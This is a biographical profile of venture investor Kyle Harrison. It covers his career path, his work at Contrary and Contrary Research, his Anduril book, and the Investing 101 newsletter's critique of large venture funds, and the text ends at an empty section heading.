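# Kyle Harrison: Venture Investor at Contrary and Writer of Investing 101

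## Who is Kyle Harrison, and how did he become a venture investor?

Kyle Harrison is an American venture investor and writer. He is a general partner at Contrary, a venture firm that Eric Tarczynski, its managing partner, founded in 2016. Harrison also founded Contrary Research, the firm's free publication on private technology companies, and writes Investing 101, a weekly Substack newsletter. Before joining Contrary in 2022, he worked at TCV, Coatue and Index Ventures, all larger investment firms.

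People outside Contrary probably know Harrison best for his newsletter, which is usually about venture capital and often critical of it. In *The McDonaldization of Venture Capital*, Harrison (2026) compared the industry to fast food, arguing that decisions that each make sense by themselves together produce a few enormous firms making similar bets. He pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had raised $23.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than a fifth of what all US venture funds raised. He also conceded that in 2022 he had expected small new firms to disrupt the big ones far more than they have.

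Other writers who cover the industry have featured this work. Four days after that essay, Retterath (2026) led his venture newsletter with its theme in *VC McDonaldization, Founder Signals Top VCs Back, The Fund I Edge*. Newcomer, which covers startups and their investors, ran another Harrison essay as an exclusive and had him on its podcast. The host of 20VC's *Why 75% of Active Investors Will Disappear in the Next Few Years* (2022) introduced him as "one of my favourite writers on the venture space", though podcast hosts tend to praise their guests.

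### How venture capital works

Venture capital firms invest in young private companies in exchange for shares. Nearly all the money in a venture fund comes from limited partners, outside investors such as university endowments and pension funds, who normally have no say in which companies the fund invests in. General partners, the senior members of the firm, help make those choices. The firm charges the limited partners an annual fee and keeps part of the profit, commonly a fifth.

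Most of the companies in a fund disappoint, so the few that succeed have to make up for the rest. According to a16z's *12 Things I Learned from Chris Dixon about Startups*, venture investors know from the outset that only one to three companies in a fund are likely to be massive successes.

Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve fail and return nothing. Six return the original $5 million each, $30 million in all, and one triples its money to $15 million. The twentieth returns forty times the investment, or $200 million. The fund ends with $245 million. After the firm takes a fifth of the $145 million profit, the limited partners have $216 million, ignoring annual fees. If the twentieth company had also failed, the fund would have ended with $45 million and lost more than half of its investors' money.

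The arithmetic depends on when the fund invests. Seed stage is a company's first substantial outside funding, often before it has much revenue. At that point, $5 million might buy a quarter of a company worth $20 million. For that quarter to be worth $200 million, the company has to reach $800 million, or more in practice, because later share sales shrink the stake. Later-stage investors buy into companies that already have customers and revenue. The same $5 million buys only half a percent of a company worth $1 billion, which would have to reach $40 billion to produce the same $200 million. Hardly any companies do, so later-stage investors settle for smaller multiples, can tolerate far fewer failures, and have to be careful about price.

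The daily work also differs. Growth investors, also called later-stage investors, concentrate on a company's financials, while early-stage investors have few numbers to look at and bet more on the founders (Fortune, 2023). One person in the Fortune article warned that someone good at one of these jobs can be very bad at the other. Harrison learned to invest on the later-stage side.

### Film, Utah and two small companies

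Kyle Harrison was a filmmaker before he became a venture capitalist, a path he discusses with Molly O'Shea in about the first five minutes of Sourcery's *Kyle Harrison, GP at Contrary on Techno Optimism, Talent Vortexes*. Before TCV, he had created "a professional services marketplace around film", according to the notes to the 20VC interview. That makes his move to investing a little less surprising, since he had already tried to build a company and venture firms often fund marketplaces.

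The names and dates for these years come mainly from business directories. Draftboard's *Kyle Harrison*, a profile on a networking site, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Sandbox Creations LLC and co-founder and chief operating officer of Go Solar Group. The Network Search's *Kyle Harrison* dates the first job to 2010–2014 and the second to 2013–2015. Neither directory describes Sandbox Creations' business, but it may well have been the film marketplace, since the dates fit and Go Solar Group clearly was not. SolarReviews' *Go Solar Group* describes a Salt Lake City installer whose founders had earlier fitted solar equipment in orphanages without grid power, and who went into business in Utah and Nevada to provide more clean energy in Africa. The evidence for Harrison's own role in the company comes only from the directories.

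He studied at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. *Kyle Harrison*, a page on the French-language financial site Zonebourse, lists an undergraduate degree from there. Draftboard also lists the University of Cambridge, but without a course, degree or date, and no other profile mentions it.

A current colleague gives better evidence of Harrison's Utah years. In *Welcoming Kyle Harrison*, Tarczynski (2022) recalled cold-emailing him 26 days after starting Contrary to find contacts in Utah and at BYU. Harrison had no obvious reason to help, but he introduced Tarczynski to about a dozen people, including the team at the investment firm Album VC, and soon became an early adviser to Contrary. So by about 2016, Harrison knew the local startup scene well enough for a stranger to seek him out.

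The directories suggest how he came to know it. The Network Search lists him as a scout for Kickstart, an early-stage fund, from 2014 to 2016. A scout finds promising young companies for a fund, usually without the power to commit its money. He is then listed as an adjunct (part-time) instructor from 2016 to 2017, a job Draftboard places at BYU. The two directories agree, but both may well draw on one profile that Harrison wrote, so their agreement adds little evidence. This history doesn't conflict with anything he or Tarczynski has written.

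### TCV, Coatue and Index Ventures

Harrison's first job at one of the big firms was at TCV, where he probably started in early 2016 or slightly before. In *Contrary*, the 2022 Investing 101 post announcing his latest move, he wrote of "almost 10 years in venture" but only "6+ years" at TCV, Coatue and Index. Tarczynski, writing on 13 May 2022, described his time at the three firms as "the better part of seven years". The estimated start date comes from counting back from that May using the two shorter figures, and The Network Search also lists 2016.

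The ten years are harder to account for. They would have to begin in about 2012, when the directories list him as running Sandbox Creations, and counting from the scouting job in 2014 gives only eight. Perhaps he included his time as a founder, or started from Kickstart and rounded up. Either way, 2016 is the best date for his start as a full-time investor. He also wrote that he was just entering his thirties in 2021, which would make him about 25 when TCV hired him.

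The Network Search places Harrison at TCV from 2016 to 2018, Coatue from 2018 to 2020, and Index from 2020 to 2022. Zonebourse dates his time at Index from January 2021 to January 2022 and adds an undated post at Solamere Capital, a Boston private equity firm. Zonebourse's account may be less reliable. It still lists him as an active director of Index, dates his start at Contrary more than four months before Tarczynski's announcement, and is the only one of the profiles to include the Solamere job.

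TCV invests in private and public technology companies that are already growing. Tarczynski described Harrison's work there as "true late-stage growth investing". The Network Search and Draftboard list his title as growth investor, while Zonebourse lists it as private equity analyst. Analyst would be a normal starting job for a 25-year-old, and the work is mostly studying companies and building financial models for more senior people. The Network Search lists seven companies alongside his TCV years, including Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, and Toast, which sells payment systems and software to restaurants.

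Coatue traded stocks before it invested in startups. Lessin recounted in *In Ambitious Gamble, Hedge Fund Coatue Launches $700 Million Early-Stage Venture Fund* that Philippe Laffont opened it in 1999 as a small technology hedge fund, a private fund that trades mainly in listed shares. It later became one of the largest investors in Silicon Valley, and Jin reported in *Coatue's Newer Growth Funds Return More Than 45% Annually, Internal Data Show* that its private technology funds had begun to outpace those of rival venture firms. The companies listed beside Harrison's name for this period include GitLab, Scale AI, and the data-software firms Databricks and Snowflake. On 20VC, the host asked him how working with the Laffonts had changed how he thinks about price and market size. Coatue is a natural place to learn about both because it can compare a private company with its listed competitors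 every day.

Index Ventures invests across a wider range of stages. Tech.eu's *Index Ventures racks up $2 billion in fresh funds* reported an $800 million venture fund and a $1.2 billion growth fund, for companies from their early days to late stages. The Network Search lists nine companies for Harrison there, including Persona, which checks people's identities online, and ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople. According to the 20VC notes, Index changed his idea of what makes a great investor more than any other place. He still seems to have worked mostly on later-stage investments. In the Investing 101 post, he described his time at all three firms as "primarily focused on later stage investments (Series B and beyond.)" Series B is typically the second big funding round after the seed stage, when a company already has a product on sale.

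Harrison was almost certainly a partner at Index. Four sources list him as a partner there and a growth investor at Coatue: the speaker bio for MLOps Community's *The Centralization of Power in AI* (2023), Venture with Grace's podcast page *Kyle Harrison* (2024), Draftboard, and The Network Search. The current bio beneath Harrison's *Introducing Contrary Research* (2022) lists him as a partner at both firms, which looks like a loose abbreviation.

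It is unclear how senior a partner Harrison was. Some venture firms reserve the title for the few people who control a fund, while others give it to employees several levels below them. Index Ventures' *Welcoming Carlos Gonzalez-Cadenas, Our Newest Partner* (2020) described the latest changes to the firm's senior investment team, including Nina Achadjian's promotion to partner, but did not name Harrison. The announcement was not a complete roster, but he may have joined at a lower rank and been promoted later, or held the title outside that senior group.

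### Who gets the credit for a deal

Harrison's bios list some very successful companies, but it is easy to read too much into them. According to his 20VC bio, which has the most careful wording, he has "led or participated in" investments including Databricks, Snowflake and GitLab. The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price and terms, usually invests the most, and often takes a board seat. Participants buy shares on those terms, and a large later-stage round may have a dozen or more of them. The wording doesn't show which role Harrison's firm had in each investment.

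It also leaves open what he did inside the firm. Signature Block's *How to break into VC* uses a flowchart by the investor Nikhil Basu Trivedi that splits the job into five tasks: finding a company, deciding to invest, winning over the founder, helping afterwards, and getting out at a profit. Different people can do each task. A junior investor might spend weeks on the analysis behind a deal and have no vote on it, and a partner might inherit a board seat from a colleague who has left. All of these people can truthfully write that they "invested in" the company. Formally, Contrary makes the investment decisions for its clients, according to the disclosure under Harrison's launch post for Contrary Research.

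The current Contrary Research bio names five companies from his years at Index and Coatue. Set beside the other profiles, they hold up unevenly.

| Company | Where The Network Search lists it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Coatue | Also named by 20VC and MLOps Community |
| Snowflake | Coatue | Also named by 20VC and MLOps Community |
| Plaid (connects apps to bank accounts) | Not listed | Only the Contrary Research bio |
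| Toast | TCV | The Contrary Research bio credits it to his time at Index and Coatue |
| Persona | Index | Also named by Draftboard |

Toast probably has a simple explanation. The bio leaves out TCV, so TCV's company may have ended up under the wrong heading. Plaid has the weakest support of the five. The Network Search also lists Gong, a sales-software company, under both Coatue and Index. Two firms can own shares in the same company, but the double entry does not show whether Harrison worked on Coatue's investment, Index's or both. It labels every company from his time at TCV, Coatue, Index and Contrary "Investor / Board", so a reader cannot tell a board seat from a minor role.

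The same problem arises with his investments at Contrary. Arena Magazine's author page, *Kyle Harrison*, lists him as an investor in Anduril, a defence company, and Ramp, which makes corporate cards and expense software. But in his 2022 Investing 101 post, Harrison named both among the companies Contrary had already backed when he arrived. He may have worked on later investments in them, in which case "has invested in" would be accurate, but Contrary first decided to invest before he was a partner there.

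YesPress' *Kyle Harrison*, one of the less careful profiles, adds Figma and Robinhood to his portfolio, though neither appears in the bios or directories above. Index had backed both companies years before Harrison worked there, and someone seems to have copied the firm's successes into his list.

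## What does he do at Contrary, and what is Contrary Research?

Kyle Harrison leads investments at Contrary and runs Contrary Research, where he sometimes writes about companies that Contrary partly owns. The main example is Anduril, a defence company he has co-written a 300-page book about.

Tarczynski had known Harrison since his cold email of 2016. Harrison advised Contrary in its early days and introduced Tarczynski to people including John Koelliker, whose company, Leland, Contrary backed five years later. The two men went their separate ways while Harrison was at TCV. They later took a walk in San Francisco and talked about the future of venture capital and what each wanted from his career, and Tarczynski spent the next year and a half trying to hire Harrison. Counting back from the May 2022 announcement puts the walk around November 2020, about when Harrison started at Index.

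In his Investing 101 post about the move, Harrison described it as the result of a search. He recalled reaching a turning point in 2021, talking to dozens of investors over several months, and listing what a venture firm designed for the next fifty years would need. He realised that Contrary already had the same ambitions. Both accounts can be true, but Harrison was hardly a neutral judge of Contrary, since its founder was an old friend who was already recruiting him.

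Timing was one of his reasons. Startup prices had begun to fall in early 2022, and he thought that good firms often grow out of bad markets, as a16z did after the financial crisis. He also believed that most venture firms offer founders much the same thing. Contrary appealed to him because it focused on people, including some who had no company yet, and because the heads of its data, design and engineering teams did more than carry out the investing partners' wishes.

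Contrary was also much smaller than his previous employers. The firm managed $198.6 million at the end of 2023, according to *CONTRARY LLC*, a web copy of its regulatory filing. FINTRX's *CONTRARY LLC*, an undated directory profile that seems more recent, lists $481 million. Even the larger figure is about a fiftieth of what a16z raised in the first nine months of 2026.

### How Contrary finds companies

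Each year Contrary picks a group of students, called Venture Partners, at universities in the United States and Canada. LeScoezec (2026) wrote in *Venture Partner Applications 2026* that they get to know people on campus who are building things and help the firm research companies. They serve until they graduate and stay in Contrary's network for life. The network also includes people with ten or more years of experience, and Harrison put its size in 2022 at hundreds of members.

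Contrary then tries to help these people before any of them has a company to invest in. If a member starts one, the firm already knows the founder and can invest at the seed stage or earlier. Members who aren't ready to start a company get introductions to promising startups that are hiring. Helping these startups hire gives them a reason to let Contrary invest. In his post, Harrison quoted Ramp's chief technology officer, who called Contrary the company's "secret hiring weapon".

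Contrary also learns from where its members choose to work. *Security through technology*, its portfolio page for Anduril, describes how several of the best engineers in the network were drawn to Anduril's early products, a surveillance tower and the software platform Lattice. Contrary noticed, spent more time with the team, and invested. Harrison calls a company that attracts talent like this a "talent vortex", and in 2022 his job was to find more of them and invest at later stages.

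Meeting founders early is probably the stronger half of the model, since few other investors compete to back twenty-year-olds who have no company. Tracking where engineers go to work probably gives Contrary less of an advantage, because many engineers also join startups that every investor has noticed. Founders Fund and General Catalyst had backed Anduril before Contrary did, according to Sourcery's *The Anduril Thesis*, an article based on an interview with Harrison. Contrary also described its reasoning after the investment had begun to look good.

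### From later-stage deals to "seed to scale"

Harrison joined Contrary to co-found its later-stage practice, and his responsibilities have grown since. By October 2023, his speaker bio at MLOps Community described him as leading "Series A and growth-stage investing". Series A is normally the first large round after the seed stage, so his role had expanded to include an earlier stage. His later author page at Arena Magazine describes him as leading Contrary's investing "from seed to scale", which covers practically everything the firm does.

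The size of the team may explain some of this. In 2022, Harrison expected to work closely with Megan Kao, who had just joined from the delivery company DoorDash. Contrary's current team page lists ten people, and Kao is not among them. Only Tarczynski, Harrison and Rachel LeScoezec have investing titles, and a separate later-stage department would make little sense with three investors.

His current biography on the Contrary Research site lists five investments:

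- Anduril
- Ramp
- Base Power, which installs home batteries
- Valar Atomics, which develops nuclear reactors
- Cursor, an AI tool for writing software

Cursor has had the best result so far. Retterath, summarising Harrison's essay on the McDonaldization of venture capital, described Cursor's sale as the biggest acquisition ever of a venture-backed company. The biography doesn't give the date or price of Contrary's investment, so Contrary's return is unclear.

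Contrary already owned shares in Anduril and Ramp when Harrison joined. He says it first invested in Anduril in July 2020, the month Anduril raised its Series C. Sourcery also identifies the Series C as Contrary's first round and adds that Contrary has invested in every round since. Contrary's portfolio page lists the Series D as its first, but the page is at least partly out of date, since it still lists Anduril as a Series E company while Contrary Research has it at Series G. Anduril raised its Series E and later rounds after Harrison joined Contrary.

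### Contrary Research

Contrary Research launched on 14 September 2022, four months after the firm announced Harrison's hiring. Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, and good information about them is hard to find. In his launch post, Harrison described the site as a place where founders, investors, employees, journalists and limited partners could learn about these companies.

In *Introducing my joining to Contrary*, Francis (2022), an early colleague, gave Harrison much of the credit for Contrary Research and recalled working out the idea with pen and paper in Harrison's San Francisco backyard many months earlier. Francis joined to build the research arm and also worked with Harrison and Kao on later-stage investments, so the research and investing teams overlapped from the beginning. The site opened with more than 25 pieces and a promise to stay free. Fourteen research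 fellows had helped over the summer.

Contrary Research's standard product is a memo, a report on one company. A memo normally opens with a thesis, the argument for why the company matters, then covers the company's founding, products and business model. Contrary Research's *Rogo* (2026), about a company that makes AI software for finance, starts with the $4.8 trillion of mergers and acquisitions in 2025 because Rogo's customers work on such deals. The site also publishes longer "deep dives" into a company or an industry.

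In *How to Read a Private Company*, published in the site's first months, Harrison (2022) suggested examining three things. The first is how the company makes money, which can be complicated. The Boring Company, for instance, depends on long government contracts and a complex mix of public financing for its tunnels. The second is the trend behind the company's growth. Vendr, which helps businesses manage their software spending, should benefit as they buy more software. The third is how well the company can hold off competitors. Harrison compared Productboard, a tool for product managers, with Jira, which software teams find hard to give up once they have organised their work in it. The hope was that product managers would become just as attached to Productboard.

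Much of the writing comes from the fellows. Contrary Research's staff page lists more than 120 of them, past and present, along with a small team that includes Harrison and the senior editor, Sachin Maini. According to Contrary Research's *Fellowship*, each group works for three months, and some members stay on as senior fellows. Contrary pays them for each finished memo and gives them access to commercial databases, and its editors comment on their drafts. This system can produce a lot of reports cheaply, but some of the writers are probably new to the companies they describe, so the quality depends heavily on the editing.

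By April 2026 Contrary Research had more than 500 company reports on its site, up from about 25 pieces at launch, an increase of about eleven a month. It also publishes a newsletter every Saturday and an annual report on technology trends, the first of which ran to more than 300 pages. The latest subscriber count it has published appears to be from June 2024, when it reported over 50,000 (Contrary Research, 2024).

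Giving all this away makes sense for a firm that depends on knowing talented people. Fellows can join Contrary's wider network. An early 2025 issue of the Contrary Research newsletter listed job openings at companies such as Carta, directly below a summary of what Carta does, and promoted a podcast interview with the founders of Base Power. A reader of a report may end up applying for a job at one of Contrary's companies.

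### The Anduril book

Harrison began writing about Anduril in October 2023, planning an ordinary deep dive. He explained in *The Anduril Thesis*, the Investing 101 post announcing the book that resulted, that the company made little sense to him without the century of military history it was reacting against. He worked on the project on and off while Anduril kept releasing new products, and it went through 35 drafts. The book came out in 2026 at 300 pages and over 100,000 words. His announcement begins "I wrote a book!", but Sourcery credits Maini as co-author and says research fellows helped.

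It draws on more than 500 sources. Harrison (2026) says in *The Anduril Thesis*, an overview on the Contrary Research site, that these include dozens of interviews with Anduril's founders. At least some of the interviews were probably conducted by other people, since Sourcery describes him going back through every one he could find.

The book's historical argument starts after the Second World War, when the United States had about 40% of the world's manufacturing capacity and its defence department paid for over a third of the world's research and development. Harrison argues that the military wasted this advantage in two steps. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, introduced a central planning and budgeting system that overloaded weapons projects with paperwork. After the Cold War, the Pentagon told its suppliers to merge, and 107 major contractors became five.

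Those that remained often worked on "cost-plus" contracts, under which the government covers the contractor's costs and adds a percentage as profit. At 10%, a $150 million project earns the contractor $15 million, and a $3 billion project earns it $300 million. Contractors therefore have little reason to keep weapons cheap or to reuse existing parts. Harrison argues that the military now has too few weapons, all of them expensive and slow to replace, while large numbers of cheap drones have proved effective in the war in Ukraine.

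Anduril's founders set out to do the reverse. The company develops products with its own money before it has a contract, builds them largely from commercial parts, and prefers to sell at a fixed price, so it pays for any overruns itself. Its products share Lattice, which combines data from many sensors and lets one operator direct several machines.

Parts of the history are shakier than the argument about incentives. In his newsletter summary, Harrison writes that McNamara's controls held spending down for a couple of years until "Korea, Vietnam, the Cold War" pushed it up again, but the Korean War ended in 1953, more than seven years before McNamara took office. Harrison also blames Boeing's decline on its merger with McDonnell Douglas. A commenter who said they had managed research investment at Boeing disagreed, blaming management methods that came later from General Electric. The commenter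 got a date wrong too, saying that the 1993 Pentagon dinner where officials urged contractors to merge came after the Boeing deal, which happened four years later.

### Writing about companies the firm owns

Contrary had owned part of Anduril for more than three years when Harrison started the book. Like other venture firms, it keeps part of its funds' profits, so it makes more money if Anduril becomes more valuable. A flattering book may help by attracting engineers, customers and later investors, and Contrary already offers companies help with recruiting.

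The book is flattering. Harrison and Maini (2026) wrote in *Anduril Industries*, the company report that accompanies the book, that of more than 500 companies the site had covered, Anduril had the chance to be the most important. The praise may be innocent, since investors are supposed to buy the companies they most admire. But investors also have reasons to keep admiring a company after they buy it, and readers can't easily tell whether the admiration or the investment came first.

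Anduril was also closely involved. Harrison thanked people there for their "exceptional help" but did not say what they did. They may have corrected technical errors, which would make the book more reliable, or influenced its judgments. One of the book's main sources is *The Kill Chain*, which Harrison and Maini cite more than 150 times. Christian Brose was already Anduril's chief strategy officer when he published it in 2020, and he is now also the company's president.

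Contrary discloses its stake in Anduril. Harrison's newsletter announcement opens with the 2020 investment, and on the Contrary Research site, an asterisk beside Anduril's name leads to a note that Contrary is an investor. The standard notice below it says that the material may be incomplete or inaccurate and is not an offer to sell shares. Contrary's *Legal Disclosures* adds that some information comes from companies Contrary has invested in, and that Contrary has not independently verified it.

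Anyone who reads these notices knows that the authors' firm has money at stake and can discount the praise accordingly, but the notices don't make the research independent. Harrison leads both the investing and the research, and Maini appears on the investment firm's team page, so the research has no editor separate from the investing side. The asterisk also leaves out the size of Contrary's stake in Anduril and what it paid. The warning about unverified information covers the whole site, so it is little help in deciding which claims about Anduril to doubt, and it probably protects Contrary more than it informs readers.

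The company report has at least one comparison that unfairly favours Anduril. Harrison and Maini set the $1.8 million that Anduril spent on lobbying in 2024 against the $2.5 billion that the older contractors had spent over two decades. The second figure is about 1,400 times the first, but it covers several companies over twenty years rather than one company in one year. If the older group consists of the five big contractors, each spent an average of $25 million a year, or about fourteen times as much as Anduril. That gap is still large enough to make the same point.

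Harrison's newsletter summary of the book lists American dependence on Chinese manufacturing, political controversy, and misinformation as key risks. All three come largely from outside Anduril. An investor considering its shares would also want to know whether its weapons might perform worse than promised and whether the share price is already too high.

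## How did Investing 101 grow, and what does he argue in it?

Harrison started Investing 101 in March 2021, while he was still at Index Ventures, as an occasional blog about how to research investments. It became weekly in 2022. Since then he has often used it to argue that very large venture funds harm many of the companies they invest in and lead smaller investors to copy them.

Investing 101's first post, *Networked Conviction*, is a long guide to studying companies with Roam Research, a note-taking program. The newsletter was then called Investing 101 2.0. The "101" stood for the fundamentals of investing and the "2.0" for the ways people were reinventing it. 20VC still used the longer name in October 2022, but Harrison had dropped the "2.0" by his last post of that year, *Having a Conversation With Yourself*.

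### A research method in Roam

Notes in Roam are made of single bullet points called blocks. A user can show one block on many pages, and Roam lists all of those places with the original. Harrison gave every company its own page with the headings of a standard investment memo, such as the company's background. He linked to these headings from a template instead of retyping them, so he could open one in the template and find every company page where he had used it.

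He filled the page by searching for the company's name with the word "breakdown" or "Substack" and copying in the best passages from articles, company filings and interview transcripts. He kept passing impressions in a separate dated log called "Daily Sentiment" so he could later see how his opinion had changed. He also collected other investors' checklists, following Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's long-time business partner, who recommended checklists because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily.

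Harrison also wanted to look for arguments against his own ideas. He quoted Munger's rule that he wasn't entitled to an opinion unless he could argue the other side better than its supporters. But Harrison explained this step mostly through quotations and didn't give keystroke-by-keystroke instructions as he did for the software, so it reads more like a goal than a procedure. At the end of the post, he disclosed that he was a personal investor in Roam.

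He traces the habit to his two years as a missionary for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. He recalled in *From Digital Sandbox To Digital Garden*, a later Investing 101 post, that he studied scripture for at least two hours a day and filled 11 study journals. After that he used Evernote, then Notion, then Roam, where his collection eventually grew too big to load on his phone. People often told him the system sounded too complicated.

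### Never missing a week

Harrison took a lot of notes but had never written consistently. He worried that nobody would read his work, and he didn't want to publish anything that didn't meet his standards. He estimated that perfectionism would have limited him to about nine posts in three and a half years.

Harrison changed his mind about writing in December 2021 because of two quotations. Wilford Woodruff, a nineteenth-century leader of Harrison's church, had urged people to keep a record of their lives, which made Harrison feel guilty about not writing. The novelist Flannery O'Connor had said that she didn't know what she thought until she read what she had written, and Harrison took this as a reason to write even if he did it badly. From the start of 2022, his one rule was not to miss a week. By the time he described the decision in *Having a Conversation With Yourself* (2024), he had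 kept to that rule through illness, holidays and a move to another state.

This is also why he tells readers that he writes for himself. At the end of each year he rereads everything and looks for recurring themes. He first did this in 2022 as an easy alternative to writing something new, and found that he had written about the power of storytelling at least ten times without noticing. A private diary could have shown him the same thing, but publishing also brings him into contact with people, which is valuable to an investor. He called this contact a "powerful side benefit" in *Having a Conversation With Yourself* (2023).

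| Date | Weeks in a row | Subscribers | Words since January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | – | A few hundred | – |
| 2024, probably April | – | Over 17,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 156 | – | 397,570 |
| End of 2025 | 208 | – | Over 520,000 |
| Late April 2026 | 225 | 26,000 | – |

The subscriber figures for 2022 and 2026 come from Harrison's Investing 101 post for week 225, and the 2024 figure comes from Sourcery's interview with him. The interview is undated, but it describes "The Glass-Half War" as his latest piece, and that 2024 essay mentions April Fool's Day. If the interview took place that April, the newsletter had gained roughly 800 subscribers a month until then and fewer than 400 a month over the next two years. The 26,000 figure appears to be the latest he has published.

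The word counts are also Harrison's own. They average about 2,550 words a week for the first three years and 2,500 for all four. In 2025 he averaged about 2,350, and in *Having a Conversation With Myself* (2025) he called it probably his weakest year for quality. He did not write a new essay every week. The year-end posts are mostly extracts, and week 225 was a lightly revised piece from July 2022.

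The weekly newsletter is free. Paying subscribers also get a journal named after the first post, *Networked Conviction: My Investing Journal*, with portfolio updates, investment ideas, and descriptions of startups he would like to see. Reletter's directory page, *Investing 101*, lists the journal's sixth issue shortly before the week-225 post. The journal is supposed to be weekly, which would put the first issue in about March 2026. But no seventh issue appears beside the next few free posts, so the earlier issues may also have been irregular, in which case he started it sooner.

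### Why he thinks fund size dictates strategy

Harrison divides venture firms into "cottage keepers", small partnerships that make a few investments, and "capital agglomerators", which raise as much money as they can and spread it across many companies. He set out the contrast in *The Puritans of Venture Capital*, which he calls his most popular piece. His reasoning starts with fund size.

Harrison says that a $1 billion sale is "meaningless" to the largest funds because of their size, and that they need companies worth more than $50 billion, a value that fewer than 50 public technology companies have ever reached. A fund that owns 15% of a company sold for $1 billion receives $150 million. That is one and a half times the size of a $100 million fund but only 3% of a $5 billion fund. To triple its money with 15% stakes, the larger fund needs companies worth $100 billion in total.

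Firms still have a reason to grow, because they also earn fees. As Harrison put it in 2022, "business building is the marketing, but asset management is the business model." At a fee of 2% a year, a $100 million fund brings in $2 million and a $15 billion fund brings in $300 million, whether or not the investments do well.

He makes this argument most fully in *The Bifurcation of Capital is Inevitable*, a 2026 essay that compares venture capital with Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's holding company. By 1994 Berkshire's net worth had grown from about $22 million to $11.9 billion, and Buffett told shareholders that he would consider only investments of at least $100 million. There were as many good small businesses as before, but buying one would have made no difference to Berkshire. Tracy Britt Cool, who had run several Berkshire companies, left in 2020 to start a firm that buys family businesses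 earning $5 million to $50 million a year, a size Berkshire had outgrown. Harrison expects the giant venture firms to leave a similar gap.

He sees a second lesson in how Berkshire holds on to companies. A venture fund has to return its investors' money, usually within seven to ten years by his account, so it must sell even its best companies. Berkshire can keep them and reinvest their profits. See's Candies, with a net worth of only $25 million, sent Berkshire more than $410 million in pre-tax profit to spend elsewhere. Berkshire could also invest its insurance float, the premiums it holds until it has to pay claims. Harrison would like someone to build a similar vehicle for unusual startups that the big funds ignore, but admits he doesn't know where its permanent money would come from.

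The comparison works better for selling than for buying. A candy maker earning $8 million will probably never matter to Berkshire, but a startup with no revenue might be worth $50 billion in fifteen years, so large venture funds have good reason to keep investing in tiny companies. In Venture Unlocked's *How should LPs think about VC fund size?*, Samir Kaji said that funds of over $1 billion make seed investments mainly for "optionality", meaning the chance to put in much more later. Small companies may therefore get enough attention from big funds. The greater risk is to a company that takes their money and turns out to be only moderately successful.

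Harrison had long cited Benchmark, an early-stage firm that kept its funds small, as proof that a firm could refuse to grow. In June 2026, Benchmark raised $2 billion. In *Venture Capital's Fourth Turning*, Harrison treated this as a turning point, but conceded that Benchmark had a practical reason, since investors need more money to take part in the larger rounds companies now raise. His Berkshire essay describes the $2 billion as a single growth fund, but Huang (2026), in *The VC Convergence Era*, reported two funds, with about $1.3 billion in the growth fund. The mistake overstates Benchmark's move into later-stage investing, though the firm did raise its first dedicated growth fund.

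One reader of the June essay explained the industry's excesses more simply, saying that near-zero interest rates had lowered the cost of being wrong. That probably explains much of the boom that ended in 2022, but not why a16z could raise $15 billion in January 2026, well after rates had risen.

### Too much money for most companies

Investors with billions to spend need companies that can take that much money. In his 2023 year-end extracts, Harrison imagined a large firm telling a founder who doesn't need help growing, "Too bad. Take the cash." By his figures, annual venture investment rose from $23 billion in 2012 to $345 billion in 2021. When the market fell, many of these investors stopped investing, and companies that had planned on another funding round couldn't cover their costs.

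Harrison worries most about founders who could have built a good business worth far less than $10 billion. If a company that has raised $15 million sells for $150 million, its founders and employees may share most of the price. If it has raised $200 million, its investors normally have the right to get their money back first, which leaves nothing for everyone else. A company that has raised that much may also have hired hundreds of people and bought customers at a loss to justify its valuation.

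Harrison's usual example is Peloton, one of the companies listed beside his years at TCV. In his 2025 essay *Conviction Capitalists*, he wrote that its market value had fallen from a peak of $46 billion to $3.4 billion, even though it had $2.5 billion in revenue and was close to breaking even. He thought it was a decent business that had taken a horrible route. Former Peloton investors were still eager to back its founder's next company because they had sold their shares at a profit.

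Peloton shows that early investors can do well while later shareholders lose heavily. It is weaker evidence that Peloton would have been a better company with less money, since it might have stayed small or lost to a competitor. Harrison has also acknowledged that Amazon, Google and others needed outside money to survive years of losses. His claim that the industry has sacrificed "a generation of startups" depends on how those companies would have done with less money, which nobody can observe.

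### Consensus and conviction

Harrison thinks investors behave this way because they can profit without a company ever becoming a good business. They need only sell at a higher price than they paid, so they try to guess what the next investor will want. In *Conviction Capitalists*, he wrote that he had seen profitable companies with at least $10 million in revenue struggle to raise money even as they doubled in size, while others with $250,000 in revenue raised several rounds in succession and doubled their valuation each time. He thought the biggest difference was consensus, by which investors wanted what they expected other investors to want.

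Harrison begins the essay with a choice he gave a frustrated young investor between two jobs. The first is to study public companies closely and put $500 million into five to ten of them. The second is to get the same sum into the five to ten hottest startup rounds, paying whatever it takes, with no need to explain what the companies do. He thinks much of venture capital now resembles the second job. He classes a16z, Sequoia and General Catalyst as driven by scale, and Founders Fund, Thrive and Greenoaks as driven by conviction. He puts Founders Fund in the conviction group partly because it cut a $1.8 billion fund in half in 2023.

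He recommends three ways for investors to show conviction. The first, his favourite and the idea behind Contrary Research, is to know more about a subject than anyone else. The second is to make an unusually large bet. The third is to do something other firms consider outside their job, as Thrive did when it bet on Carvana, an unpopular public company, and made more than $500 million.

His main example of a large bet is Thrive's investment in the payments company Stripe. Several famous firms had already backed Stripe when Thrive first invested in 2014. Less than a year later, Thrive offered to invest at double Stripe's last valuation of $1.75 billion, and put in almost a fifth of its fund. But a consensus investor would also pay double for a company that leading firms already admire. The difference is in Thrive's reasons, which an outsider can't easily check.

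Nearly all his examples of conviction turned out well. An investor who had put a fifth of a fund into a company that collapsed would have shown just as much conviction, but probably wouldn't be in the essay. Harrison is aware of this problem. The piece he reissued in week 225 is about how success makes people excuse behaviour they would otherwise condemn, with Uber and WeWork as the main comparison. He has also written that conviction isn't enough, because an investor has to be right.

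Harrison also has a stake in this argument. Contrary is a small firm that competes with the giant firms, so it benefits if founders become wary of them. But it also needs them, since its early investments gain value when bigger firms buy in at higher prices. In the June 2026 essay, Harrison described introducing one of Contrary's companies to several large firms for its latest funding round and nearly laughing when one of them called the company undifferentiated.

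### The 75% forecast

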